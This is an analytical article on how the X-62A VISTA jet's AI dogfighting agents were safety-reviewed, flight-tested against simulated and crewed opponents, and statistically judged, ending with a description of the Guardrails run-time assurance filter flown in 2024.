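During the December 2022 flights, engineers could switch from one program's agents to the other's in minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In several cases, pilots completed tests for both programs within hours of each other. Revised agents could also fly again within hours.

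A new safety review takes much longer than that. Under the 412th Test Wing supplement, a team normally requests a review three to five working days before it sends out the documents, and reviewers then have at least three working days to read them. The board therefore normally meets at least six working days after the request, and it may then ask for changes. The supplement came out after the December flights, but a board very probably did not review each new agent under the earlier rules either.

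The team's approval must have allowed for changes. The Air Force Test Center sends major changes back to independent reviewers and the approving commander. A change is major if it could alter the risk level, introduces a new hazard or takes the test beyond the approved conditions. A squadron commander can approve minor changes, which stay within the approved safety plan, or the approving commander can permit them in advance.

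If the safety plan assumed that an agent might send any command, a new agent that flew within the same limits might not require changing the plan. This is probably why the team could revise agents so quickly, though no one involved has described the paperwork.

### "Flight-critical" but not "safety of flight critical"

Kohler's description "flight-critical" seems to contradict the 2001 briefing, in which Thurling and Landers said the VSS software was "NOT safety of flight critical". Engineers could change it and have the aircraft ready to fly in less than an hour, with little paperwork.

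The two phrases probably describe different things. The ACE software was flight-critical because it controlled the aircraft, so a mistake in it could send the jet the wrong way. Software is critical to safety of flight if a mistake in it could endanger the aircraft or crew even when the safeguards work. By that test, an error in the VSS's imitation of another aircraft was not critical in 2001, because a trip or the pilot could disconnect the VSS.

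This explanation is limited because the briefing predates SACS and describes computers that the 2022 upgrade replaced. It also can't apply to the software that runs the trips or the disconnect, since an error there could disable the protection. The Air Current's report that the core of the trip system was unchanged suggests that the team did not change this software. But the VSS main menu shown in the 2001 briefing includes an entry for safety trips, so the trips had at least some connection to the computers that engineers were reprogramming.

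Whether software is critical to safety depends on the hazard. An agent's mistake in load factor may be harmless because a trip will catch it. But if no trip prevents collisions, the same agent is critical to safety whenever it flies close to another aircraft.

### What still needs checking

A change that doesn't need a new safety review still needs several checks. The public sources don't give the ACE team's own list, but the general rules, the 2001 briefing and the Have Leash analysis suggest what should be on it:

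- **Which software has changed.** Engineers have to confirm that the change does not affect the trips, the pilot's disconnect or the normal F-16 control laws. If it does, the argument for flying an unproven agent may no longer hold.
- **Whether the parts still work together.** Hobbs and colleagues list mismatched units and late commands among the possible causes of an accident. If a revised agent requested a speed of 400 knots and the receiving computer read the number as feet per second, the jet would slow toward 237 knots.
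- **Whether the simulated aircraft still behaves correctly.** For a new aircraft model in the VSS, Thurling and Landers describe comparing its responses to standard control inputs with reference data, first on the ground and then in flight. The contractor and Veridian both had to agree that the model was right.
- **Whether the test is still within its approved limits.** A new agent that needs a lower altitude floor or a smaller separation would require a major change to the safety plan.
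- **Whether the test cards are still right.** The crew must fly from approved cards, and the team can't rearrange them in a way that skips part of a safety build-up.

Permission can also be suspended because of what happens on a flight. The Air Force Test Center requires a team to stop the affected tests after an "unexpected test event", such as exceeding a safety limit or getting a result that differs from the simulation's predictions and makes it unsafe to continue. An independent safety officer must confirm the event. The team then explains what happened and how it plans to continue, and only the commander who approved the test, or someone more senior, can let it resume.

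A single safety trip would probably not count as such an event, because the trip is a planned precaution and the team expects some agents to cause one. Trips that happened much more often than expected could count, and so could a trip that nobody could explain. A team that revises its agents every few hours has to tell these cases apart quickly, or it may fly the next agent with the same fault.

Retraining causes a further problem when the opponent is a real aircraft. A build-up works because each safe flight gives the team some evidence that the next, slightly harder one will also be safe. If engineers retrain the agent between the two flights, part of that evidence is about an agent that is no longer flying. The team can repeat the earlier steps with the new agent or argue from simulation that the relevant behavior hasn't changed. It is not public which of these the ACE team did, or after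 how large a change.

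## Flying the tests, from simulated opponents to a live dogfight

The X-62A first flew against simulated opponents, and nine months later an agent flew it nose to nose with a crewed F-16. Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant, told reporters that the team wanted to isolate variables and then "slowly open up the envelope of things that we're testing", according to The War Zone. The first flights tested whether an agent could control the jet at all. Later flights added a second aircraft, and then let the agent decide how fast the two approached each other.

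### December 2022: two programs and no live opponent

ACE shared the 12 flights of December 1–16 with AACO, an Air Force Research Laboratory program. According to the lab, AACO's goal was an AI autopilot that could handle basic flying and navigation as well as combat and intelligence gathering. AACO's agents fought one-on-one beyond visual range, where pilots can't see each other and rely on radar and long-range missiles. ACE's agents fought other AI agents within visual range.

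Close-in fighting was probably a harder test for the aircraft than fighting beyond visual range, where an agent can take minutes to get into position. In a dogfight, an agent has reason to pull hard from the start, which brings the jet closer to its safety trips.

Agents from both programs had to stay inside the real airspace over Edwards, and the laboratory reports that they did. This is harder in wind than in a simulator with still air, because the fight drifts while the boundaries stay fixed. A 60-knot wind carries the fight one nautical mile every minute.

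All four of ACE's developers flew agents that month. Hefron, the program manager, told DARPA that each flight included many test points, with different starting positions, simulated opponents and simulated weapons. He explained in Popular Science's *Why DARPA put AI at the controls of a fighter jet* that the crews also spent part of each flight checking that the newly upgraded jet worked.

The Air Force says the flights began on December 1, while Popular Science cites a Breaking Defense report that they began on December 9. Both dates could be right if AACO flew first, though DARPA dates its own flights to "early December".

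Lockheed Martin's figure of more than 17 hours is almost certainly the total flight time for all 12 flights. Hefron said each ACE flight lasted about an hour and a half. If the AACO flights were as long, 12 flights would total 18 hours. Lockheed Martin's release at one point describes a single "17-plus hour flight", and Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* describes tests over "a 17-hr. period". Neither description can be right, since DARPA's flights alone took several days.

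Lockheed Martin also says that an agent flew the jet for those 17 hours, which is very unlikely. That would mean 85 minutes of agent control per flight, leaving about five minutes of a 90-minute flight for takeoff, system checks, setting up each test point and landing. The agent almost certainly flew for less time, but nobody has published the actual figure.

### What differed from the simulator

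Neither Hefron nor Valpiani, who spoke of "many deviations", listed the differences from simulation, but other accounts identify a few, along with some corrections.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Hefron said that the simulations had not included rules on how "not to break the airplane" by exceeding its structural limits. The team added these rules before the live flights. Without them, an agent might have made turns that the airframe couldn't take.

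Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that humidity and wind are among the things that make moving from simulation to real flight very difficult. She was commenting from outside the program, so her remark isn't evidence that either caused trouble on the X-62A.

The team made other corrections after flying, such as Shield AI's fix for the agent that closed too fast. The Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times that flight data went back into the simulator for the software to learn from. Gray, the chief test pilot, told the AP that until the software actually flies, "it's all guesswork". According to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers updated the flight control laws overnight and reprogrammed the jet to fly the next morning.

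In comments to Popular Science, Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, asked whether an agent could recover if the jet stalled or did something else unexpected. On the X-62A, an agent would rarely have the chance to try, because a safety trip is supposed to disconnect it first. The safeguards that made the flights possible therefore also kept the team from learning how an agent copes after losing control.

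### From December to a live opponent

After the December flights, the X-62A went through what Lockheed Martin called routine inspections. It was flying again by March 2023, when a video showed it in formation with two other crewed aircraft, an F-16 and an F-22. No account describes an agent controlling the X-62A on that flight.

ACE flew in three test windows between December 2022 and September 2023. The first was in December, and the last was presumably in September. The dates of the middle window and what the agents did in it are not public.

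Valpiani said the agents had to show in simulation that they were routinely safe before each move to live engagements. He also said that students at the Test Pilot School played a major part in designing the tests. Neither he nor Hefron said how many clean flights the team required or who decided that an agent was ready for the next step.

The first fights against a crewed F-16 took place over a couple of weeks in September, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Agents from all four developers took part. The Johns Hopkins agent served as a benchmark for the others, according to Aerospace America.

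The team started with defensive maneuvers, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. A fighter is on the defensive when its opponent is behind it, and on the offensive when the positions are reversed. The officials didn't explain why they chose this order, but the aircraft's relative positions may explain it.

When the X-62A is in front, the F-16's pilot largely controls the distance between the jets because he can see the X-62A and back off if it does something odd. The agent could still surprise him by slowing abruptly or turning across his path, so the team would have wanted to see that it did neither before letting it attack.

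When the X-62A is behind the F-16, the agent controls the distance between them, and the F-16's pilot has to look over his shoulder to see the X-62A. An agent that closes too fast is most dangerous in this position, although the approach is still fairly slow. If the X-62A is 50 miles per hour faster than the F-16, it takes 27 seconds to close a gap of 2,000 feet, which gives both crews time to notice a bad approach and stop it.

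In a nose-to-nose pass at the speeds flown in September, the same gap closes in about a second. Neither crew could count on correcting a mistake that late, so the agent had to keep its distance reliably before the team tried such a pass. The earlier stages could provide some evidence that it would, but an agent that follows another jet safely may not pass one safely, since the two maneuvers call for different actions.

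The War Zone reports that the safety trips included code to help avoid collisions in midair and with the ground, but it probably confused the trips with requirements for the agents. The technical accounts of the trip system don't mention such code, and the outlet wrongly calls the trips part of the agents. The Defense Department's program update, quoted by DefenseScoop, lists collision avoidance among the requirements that the team trained and tested agents to meet. If The War Zone did confuse the two, the September flights still relied on the agent's training and the people watching to prevent collisions.

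Hefron told reporters that riding with an AI agent "wasn't terribly different" from flying with a human student, because an instructor doesn't always know what a student is thinking either.

### How the agent located its opponent

Hefron said the team fitted flight pods to both aircraft to create a data link. The F-16 transmitted its state, such as its position and motion, and the X-62A's systems passed this on to the agent. The agent relied on this data instead of seeing the F-16. ACE had planned this approach from the start because the program's managers expected perception to be difficult.

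The agent could receive the opponent's position over a data link wherever the opponent was, including directly behind it. An F-16's radar, by contrast, covers only a cone in front of the nose, and a pilot loses sight of an opponent who passes beneath his own aircraft.

Valpiani called this information "perfect state data", while Hefron said it contained noise and wasn't as clean as a simulator's. Hefron's description is more exact, since any measurement made in flight contains some error. Valpiani was probably comparing the link with onboard sensors, whose data would have been much worse.

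He also gave a good reason for starting with the link. If an agent with its own sensors turned the wrong way, engineers would have to find out whether it had misjudged the opponent's position or chosen a bad maneuver. With reliable position data, they could concentrate on the maneuver.

The agent's safety depended on a radio connection to the aircraft it had to avoid. If the link failed for one second in a nose-to-nose pass and the agent kept using the last position it had received, it would overestimate the distance to the F-16 by about 1,760 feet. A system can estimate the opponent's current position from its last known speed and direction, but this works badly when the opponent is turning hard. The public accounts don't explain what the ACE agents did when data stopped arriving.

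An enemy would not transmit his position. Search lists real-world sensors and non-cooperative opponents among what the X-62A did not integrate. The Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin began to address the sensor gap in the 2026 intercepts, when the jet carried a Legion Pod, an infrared search-and-track sensor that followed a live T-38 trainer and fed the data to an agent. Sensing is easier in an intercept than in a dogfight, however, because the target can stay in front of the sensor.

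### The other pilot and the weapons

Much less is known about the pilot of the F-16. FLYING identifies the opponents as Air Force test pilots, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they flew stock F-16s. The War Zone says the human opponent made "unknowable independent decisions", which suggests the pilot could choose maneuvers freely.

That freedom must have had limits. The fights took place under Air Force training rules, and he carried the pod that sent his position to the agent. In the first defensive set-ups, the team may have had him follow a fixed plan to compare one agent with another, but his instructions have not been published. It is unclear whether he could pull the F-16's full 9 g or had to stay within the X-62A's lower limits. The limit he flew under would have greatly affected how fair the fights were, with little effect on safety.

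The weapons were simulated in the December flights and in a similar fight in May 2024. Officials did not describe the weapons in the September fights, but no account mentions real ones, which would have added a hazard without helping the test.

Agents still had to follow rules about when to fire. According to the Defense Department, the team trained and tested them on "weapons engagement zones" and "clear avenues of fire". The first term usually means the region in which a weapon can reach its target, and the second a line of fire with no one else in it. Checking these rules requires the same position data as flying the fight, so an error in that data could make an agent fly too close and also make a forbidden shot look permissible.

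### What the 21 flights include

The Defense Department's count of 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023 probably covers only ACE. The department gave the number in an update on ACE, and The War Zone says the flights were "in support of ACE". Kohler credits ACE's team with the software changes made during those flights. None of these accounts mentions AACO.

Popular Science reports that DARPA ran some of the 12 December flights and the Air Force Research Laboratory ran the others, which makes it unclear how many of the 21 flights took place in 2023. The number is nine if the 21 include all 12 December flights, and higher if they include only ACE's share. For example, if ACE flew six of the December flights, it flew 15 times in 2023.

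It is also unclear whether the 21 flights include the September dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine says all 21 were "non-dogfight" missions flown beforehand. ACE's agents were already dogfighting simulated opponents in December, so the magazine may mean flights without a live opponent. That fits the department's dates only if the count stopped just before the F-16 joined. Kohler's total seems to include the dogfights, because he gives it after describing the progress from the agents' first installation to the fights against a human.

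| Stage | Dates | Opponent | Flights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, within visual range | December 2022 | AI agents in a computer | Part of a shared 12 | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| AACO, beyond visual range | December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | The rest of the 12 | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| ACE, middle test window | Between December 2022 and September 2023 | Not public | Not public | The War Zone |
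| ACE, live dogfights | September 2023, over a couple of weeks | Crewed F-16 | Not public | Breaking Defense |
| Official total for ACE | December 2022 to September 2023 | Simulated, then probably crewed | 21 | The War Zone |
| Further dogfights | September 2023 to May 2024 | Probably crewed F-16s | About two dozen | Los Angeles Times |
| Kendall's flight | May 2, 2024 | Crewed F-16 | 1 | Hatch and Kozaitis |

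The two dozen later flights at least equal the official total but have received far less attention. The Associated Press describes them only as "similar" to the first AI-controlled dogfight, so some may have used other kinds of opponents.

### Kendall's flight

Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall, the service's top civilian official, flew in the X-62A on May 2, 2024. FlightGlobal gives the date as May 3, almost certainly by mistake, since the Air Force and an Associated Press photo caption in Newsday both give May 2. FlightGlobal also dates the first dogfights to April 2024, but that is when officials announced them.

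Kendall sat in front and a safety pilot sat behind him. Their opponent was a crewed F-16 whose pilot had 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, Kendall said at a conference, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They tried three versions of the AI in about 10 to 12 situations, with simulated short-range missiles or the gun. Kendall said at another event that he started the automation each time with a button on his stick, DefenseScoop reported.

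The flight lasted about an hour, so each situation took five or six minutes at most, including setup. The Associated Press reported speeds of more than 550 miles per hour and a load of 5 g. If both occurred at once, the jet was turning at about 11 degrees a second and would have needed 16 seconds to reverse direction. The load was well below the 6.8 g limit in the 2001 briefing but would still have been hard on a passenger who wasn't used to it. The two jets came within 1,000 feet of each other, at or slightly inside the minimum separation that Shield AI describes.

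As a test, this flight added little to what the team had already done. The agents had been fighting crewed F-16s since September, and the X-62A's front seat did not require a pilot. The flight mainly showed the Air Force's confidence in the system, since the service was willing to put its own secretary aboard and invite reporters to watch.

The Air Force published two versions of its account of Kendall's flight, which differ on how much the agents flew. According to one, neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls "throughout several test runs". According to the other, *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, by Hatch and Kozaitis, neither touched them during "the entire test flight". The first version is more believable, since the safety pilot normally flies the jet to the test area and lands it.

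## Judging the flight record

Officials made four main claims about the September 2023 dogfights: that safety pilots never had to disconnect an agent, that the agents broke no training rules, that they flew well, and that the flights proved people can use learned software safely in the air. Each claim needs different evidence, most of which is not public.

Reports of the flights tend to run four kinds of event together:

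| Event | Example | What officials have said |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot takeover | The safety pilot sees the agent turn toward the F-16 and disconnects it | None during the dogfights |
| Safety trip | The agent pulls too hard and the aircraft disconnects it | No count |
| Rule violation | The jets pass 900 feet apart when the minimum is 1,000 | None |
| Poor tactics | The agent lets the F-16 get behind it | The agents "performed well" |

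A takeover, a trip or a training rule violation can happen without the other two. An agent that pulls too hard may cause a trip without breaking a training rule. A pass at 900 feet breaks the separation rule, but no trip is known to prevent it, and the safety pilot may have no time to react. An agent that flew straight and level, like the weakest practice opponent in the AlphaDogfight Trials, would lose a short fight but could get through it with no takeover, trip or violation.

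### Takeovers and trips

Kohler writes that the safety pilots didn't have to use their disconnect switch "during the dogfights". AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* extends this to all 21 test flights. Some support for the broader claim comes from Hefron, the program manager, who told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots never had to take control from the AI in the earlier flights either.

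The words "have to" leave room for judgment. A safety pilot might stop a test point early because he dislikes how the fight is developing, and someone must then decide whether he had to. To check the claim, an outsider would need a log of every time an agent stopped flying, including who or what disconnected it and why.

Such a log would also show how many safety trips there were. No public source gives a count for ACE, and DARPA's announcement of the dogfights, *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), doesn't mention trips. The aircraft could have tripped repeatedly without anyone touching the switch. Defense News reports that the pilots "never had to take over flying", but this is probably a paraphrase of the claim about the switch. Taken literally, it would also rule out trips during the dogfights, because the safety pilot has to fly the jet after a trip.

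Gray, the chief test pilot, described to The Air Current what a trip feels like, so he has presumably experienced some. His description isn't evidence that an AI agent caused one, because ordinary experimental control laws had been tripping the aircraft for decades.

Without a count of trips, nobody outside the program can tell how much of the clean record is due to the agents and how much to the aircraft. Suppose two agents each fly 200 test points without a takeover. One never causes a trip, while the other causes 40, and the aircraft disconnects it safely each time. The official statement would be true of both, but the second agent is much worse at staying inside the envelope.

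Trips would also give better statistics than accidents, because they are presumably more common. Ten trips in 200 test points would put the true rate between about 2 and 9 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Engineers could then see whether retraining lowered the rate.

Reports on later flights have the same gap. Lockheed Martin gives the number of intercepts that agents flew in 2026 but not the number of trips or takeovers. Singletary and colleagues published more about the 2024 tests of their safety software. They report completing all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Their measurements also show that the load factor sometimes went slightly past those limits, which the count of completed test points does not reveal.

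### Rule violations

Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant, said that "there were no violations of the training rules" in the test campaign. He began the same sentence, which The Debrief quotes in full, by saying that the X-62A's safety features had allowed the team to take "elevated technical risk". The aircraft would disconnect the agents near many of its limits, which could have stopped some mistakes before they became violations.

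This claim matters more to Valpiani's case than the one about takeovers. He told Defense One (*An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, 2024) that trust in ACE means complying with "well-codified norms" while achieving the objectives of the fight. Many of the rules are numerical, so outsiders could apply much of that standard if they had the data. The F-16 was already transmitting its position to the X-62A, so the team could have calculated the distance between the jets throughout each fight. A table of closest approaches, lowest altitudes and early stops would largely settle whether the flights met the standard.

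The few public figures are consistent with Valpiani's claim. The closest distance his deputy, Karlen, gave for the September fights was 2,000 feet, twice the minimum Shield AI describes. Valpiani's mention of 500 feet probably referred to dogfights in general. The closer pass on Kendall's flight came in May 2024, after Valpiani's statement.

It is less clear what the team counted as a violation. Some rules depend on judgment, such as the duty to stop when a dangerous situation is developing, so a clean record on those means nobody judged a situation dangerous enough to count. Officials also haven't explained how they treated simulated opponents. An agent that flew within 500 feet of a simulated opponent would endanger nobody, but the same maneuver against a real F-16 would break the separation rule. If the team counted such cases and still found none, the claim of no violations covers many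 more fights and is considerably stronger.

An agent can also obey the rules and still be unpleasant to fly against. In early test flights, Shield AI's agent closed too fast for a gun shot and pilots asked for a change, though if Valpiani is right, it had broken no rules.

### Who won

Hefron and Valpiani wouldn't say how often the agents won. Defense One and Breaking Defense report that they cited national security, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Hefron cited classification. Hefron also argued that asking who won doesn't capture the nuance of a test with many objectives.

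Both reasons for withholding the win rate are plausible. It would help an adversary judge how good the agents were, and it would be hard to interpret without knowing what the F-16's pilot was allowed to do. But without a published measure, "performed well" remains the opinion of the people who ran the test.

Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, was less guarded at a defense conference in December 2023, where he said that DARPA had just briefed him on combat between crewed and uncrewed fighters. "The AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test," he said, according to DefenseScoop. He could have been referring to the September flights, simulator fights or both. The test's structure also matters because the agents received the opponent's position over a data link, and the starting positions can largely decide a dogfight.

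Kendall attributed the wins to reaction time, saying that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and the AI needs a microsecond. This exaggerates the advantage, because the aircraft responds no faster when a computer flies it. The AlphaDogfight agent PHANG-MAN sent a command every 20,000 microseconds, and a real jet then takes tenths of a second to build up g. An agent that starts a 6.8 g turn at 400 knots three-tenths of a second before its opponent gains about 5.5 degrees of heading. That is useful in a gun fight, but much smaller than the "orders of magnitude" Kendall described.

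In May 2024, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times that some AI versions being tested on the X-62A were "already beating human pilots", without giving the number of wins or the conditions. This report and Kendall's remark make it likely that agents won at least some of the live fights, but neither is enough to estimate how many.

Even a published score would mean little without the number of fights. If an agent won seven out of ten fights, its long-run win rate could be from about 35 to 93 percent. Shield AI's readiness standard is more informative than a single score because it separates fights the agent starts with an advantage from those it starts at a disadvantage. But the company hasn't published any flight results in that form.

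### What 21 clean flights can show

If the claim that the agents are safe means that they rarely need rescuing, it is a claim about a rate. Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* on every flight of forcing the safety pilot to take over. The chance that it gets through *n* flights without a takeover is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper bound:

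*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 21 flights the bound is about 13 percent. An agent that needed rescuing on 13 percent of its flights would still have about a one-in-20 chance of completing all 21 without a rescue. Its true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the flights alone can't establish that.

The calculation for flight hours is similar. If events occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), which gives an upper bound on λ of about 3/*T*. For 17 hours without an event, the bound is about 0.18 per hour, or one event every 5.7 hours. But Lockheed Martin's figure of more than 17 hours covers only December 2022, includes AACO's flights and almost certainly counts time when no agent was flying. If agents flew for half of those hours, the bound doubles to about 0.35 per hour.

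Counting test points instead of flights doesn't lower the bound on the risk per flight. If each of the 21 flights had ten test points, 210 test points without an event would put the chance of an event below 1.4 percent per test point. But an event could happen at any of a flight's ten test points, so the bound per flight would still be 13 percent.

| Flying without an event | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
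| 5 flights | 45% per flight |
| 10 flights | 26% per flight |
| 21 flights | 13% per flight |
| 300 flights | 1% per flight |
| 17 hours | 0.18 per hour |
| 300,000 hours | 1 per 100,000 hours |

One jet would have to fly day and night for 34 years to log 300,000 hours. Hobbs and colleagues write that traditional verification of an autonomous control system may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. By the formula above, 300 billion hours without an event would show a rate below one event per 100 billion hours, a far stricter standard than any fighter meets. But their conclusion that this much testing is impractical also holds for 300,000 hours.

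The record also can't show that the agents are as safe as human pilots. To argue that dogfighting is dangerous, Valpiani cited dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the last few decades. Those fleets have flown so often that a collision on any one flight is very unlikely. Ordinary fighter pilots would almost always complete 21 flights without one, so an agent that does the same could be as safe as they are or many times more dangerous.

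### Why even these bounds are generous

The formula assumes that the same agent flew every time, but in ACE, agents from four developers flew, engineers kept revising them, and the crew could switch between versions of one agent from fight to fight, according to Defense One. If one version flew only three times, its clean record would show only that its risk was below 63 percent per flight.

That figure is too pessimistic, because a revised agent is usually much like the one before it, and engineers made many of the changes to remove faults. But a change can also introduce a fault. How much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on what changed, and those details aren't public.

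The team also chose the conditions, starting with easier set-ups and working up to nose-to-nose passes. Suppose an agent never makes a serious mistake in the easier fights but makes one on 30 percent of flights that include nose-to-nose passes. If it flew only three such flights, it would have a 34 percent chance of a clean record. Adding more of the easier flights would lower the calculated bound without making the agent safer in the harder ones.

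The official claim about takeovers covers only the dogfights, and nobody has published how many flights included them. Defense News dates the earlier agent flights to December 2022 and April 2023, so April was probably the middle of the three test windows. If a third of the 21 flights, or seven, were dogfights against the crewed F-16, the upper bound on the takeover rate in those fights is 35 percent per flight. If Air & Space Forces Magazine is right that all 21 flights took place before the dogfights, none of them count toward that bound.

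### What the flights were designed to do

Hefron told Defense One that the program's purpose was to "establish a pathway" for showing that the team could test agents safely in air combat. That answers these criticisms well, because the program wasn't trying to estimate a failure rate. Given its purpose, it made sense to change the software often, even though doing so weakened the statistics.

A short flight program is good at finding common faults. A fault that appears on 20 percent of flights and stays in the software has a 99 percent chance of appearing at least once in 21 flights, while a fault that appears on one flight in 1,000 has a 2 percent chance. Early in development, engineers most need to find the common faults, such as the one in the agent that closed too fast.

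Flying also shows engineers whether the simulator behaves like the aircraft, which they can't learn by simulating more fights. At its claimed rate, Shield AI could simulate 300,000 hours of dogfights, or 3.6 million fights of five minutes each, within a few days. An AACO official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that flying the agents was critical to "validate the difference" between the simulator and live flight.

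Even a few flights could give engineers more reason to trust a large body of simulations of fights they hadn't flown, if the measured turns, closing speeds and separations matched the predictions. The ACE team may have compared predicted and measured results, but it hasn't published a comparison.

Valpiani makes a broader argument about how the aviation industry develops software, calling the team's ability to load new software while the jet was waiting to take off "a paradigm change". Kohler quotes him as saying the team "fundamentally changed the conversation" by showing that such flights can be safe and responsible. DARPA's Hefron made a similar case for the aircraft in 2023, saying VISTA let the team learn and revise much faster than other aircraft would.

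This claim about method is fairly well supported. In less than a year, several organizations went from putting learned software in control of a crewed fighter to flying it in close combat. They found faults, corrected them and flew again, with no known accident. Before that, a skeptic could have argued that nobody would responsibly approve such flights. A measured comparison with another program would still help, because "much faster" is the judgment of a manager whose program chose this aircraft.

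"Proved" is harder to assess because officials use it for claims of different strength. Kohler writes that the flights proved it is "possible" to use non-deterministic AI safely in aerospace. One good example can support that claim, and ACE arguably provides one for an aircraft with the X-62A's protections. Kohler also predicts that the work will be a foundation for AI advances that are "both safer and more reliable" in commercial and military aviation, but 21 flights of one experimental jet can't establish that for other systems.

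In July 2026, DARPA said the ACE flights had "proved an AI agent could autonomously pilot a fighter jet in a dogfight". This is a claim about what is possible, and the flights support it well if "autonomously" allows for a safety pilot and automatic safety trips. Valpiani, by then a DARPA program manager, said in the same announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in war. In 2024, he had told Breaking Defense that there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

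According to DefenseScoop, Kendall said that ACE's successes contributed to his decision to go ahead with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Air Force's program to build drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. The flights were a reasonable basis for investing in further development, but a poor one for assuming that agents could already fly those drones safely.

### Assessments from outside the program

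Almost everything public about the results comes from people who ran, supplied or paid for the flights. No auditor, certification authority or independent test organization appears to have published an assessment of them. The safety board's independent review took place before the flights and assessed only their risk. The program was a finalist for the 2023 Collier Trophy, an aerospace award, which shows respect within the industry but doesn't verify the results.

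The Air Current reports "intense debate" within aviation over how to establish that machine-learning software is safe, and presents the X-62A as one approach. Hobbs and colleagues, working outside the ACE test team, describe the safety analysis for a proof-of-concept flight as only part of what an operational system would need. Their study, led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, predates the ACE flights and concerns a different test, but the distinction applies equally to ACE.

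The most direct criticism comes from Search, the Air Force test pilot, in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*. He calls VISTA the state of the art but says it takes too much money and time to support the Air Force's plans for more than a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft. He adds that its tests covered only air combat and did not include contested environments, such as those where an enemy jams the data link. Search had a reason to emphasize VISTA's shortcomings because he was introducing his own simulation software. But his point about the missing conditions doesn't depend on that software, and even many successful flights without those conditions would not show how an agent copes with them.

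## Replacing the safeguards on other aircraft

When an agent on the X-62A makes a mistake, the aircraft can disconnect it and leave a safety pilot flying an ordinary F-16. Other aircraft don't have VISTA's safety trips, and a drone has no pilot aboard. A team flying an agent on one of them needs another way to keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope and away from the ground, other aircraft and the edge of its airspace. The team also has to decide who or what flies the aircraft if the agent fails.

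### Disconnecting the agent or correcting it

A run-time assurance system can replace an agent's command or adjust it. Hobbs and colleagues call the first approach switching, in which the system flies a prepared safety maneuver and then returns control to the agent. They call it latched if the system keeps control until some condition is met. The second approach, a filter, makes small changes to the agent's commands. Hobbs and colleagues class VISTA's trips as switching, although a trip works more like a latch because the crew has to reset the VSS before the agent can fly again.

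The F-16 fleet's automatic ground collision avoidance system is another switching system. Singletary and colleagues explain that when it predicts the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It was designed partly for pilots who have lost consciousness, so it doesn't need anyone to take over immediately.

Disconnecting an agent is simple, but it ends the test point, and someone or something else must then fly the aircraft. Correcting the agent's commands lets it keep flying, even at the edge of a limit. This is more useful on a drone, where there may be nobody to take over in time.

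However, a filter has to predict where the aircraft is going, so it needs a good model of the aircraft and reliable position data. It can also hide a bad agent. If an agent steers at the airspace boundary 100 times and the filter turns it away each time, the agent has a clean record unless someone counts the corrections. If the filter also runs during training, the agent may learn to rely on it.

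### How the Guardrails filter works

In September 2024, the Test Pilot School flew a filter called Guardrails on the X-62A. It has a backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter, and it works in four steps:

1. The filter predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began the backup maneuver now.
2. It calculates the margin to each limit at every point on that path and keeps the smallest, *h*. It also checks that the aircraft would complete the turn within the prediction period.
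3. It calculates λ = exp(−β max(0, *h*)), where β is a positive number that the engineers choose.
4. It sends the aircraft this command:

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot's command passes through almost unchanged. When *h* falls to zero, λ is 1 and the aircraft follows only the backup maneuver.

The filter measures the margin along the predicted path because the aircraft's present position alone can be misleading. Suppose a jet is in a 10-degree dive at 400 knots and 19,340 feet, 640 feet above an altitude floor of 18,700 feet. An immediate 2.5 g pull-out would take about 140 feet, so the margin, *h*, is about 500 feet. In a 30-degree dive from the same height and speed, the pull-out would take about 1,210 feet and the jet would go through the floor.

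Now suppose the pilot is pushing the nose down by requesting 0.5 g, the backup maneuver requests 2.5 g, and β is 0.002 per foot. These numbers are invented because Singletary and colleagues don't give their value of β.

| Smallest predicted margin, *h* | λ | Load factor sent to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ft | 0.02 | 0.54 g |
| 1,000 ft | 0.14 | 0.77 g |
| 500 ft | 0.37 | 1.24 g |
| 100 ft | 0.82 | 2.14 g |
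| 0 ft | 1.00 | 2.50 g |

A larger β delays the correction and makes it more abrupt. With β at 0.004, λ would still be only 0.14 at 500 feet.

If the pilot's and the backup maneuver's commands stayed constant, they would balance at 1 g when *h* was about 690 feet, and the jet could fly level there while the pilot kept pushing. In practice, the backup maneuver would command less g as the nose came up, so the two would balance closer to the floor. Still, a filter of this kind can hold an aircraft away from a limit without ever taking full control.

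### What the 2024 flights tested

The school flew 14 test points in five flights between September 9 and 20. The load tests came first, and the jet slightly overshot its limits of 0.2 and 4 g. In these tests, Guardrails capped the requested load, partly to prevent safety trips, and did not predict a path. The designers say that setting the cap slightly inside the limit or using a better model of the actuators could prevent the overshoots.

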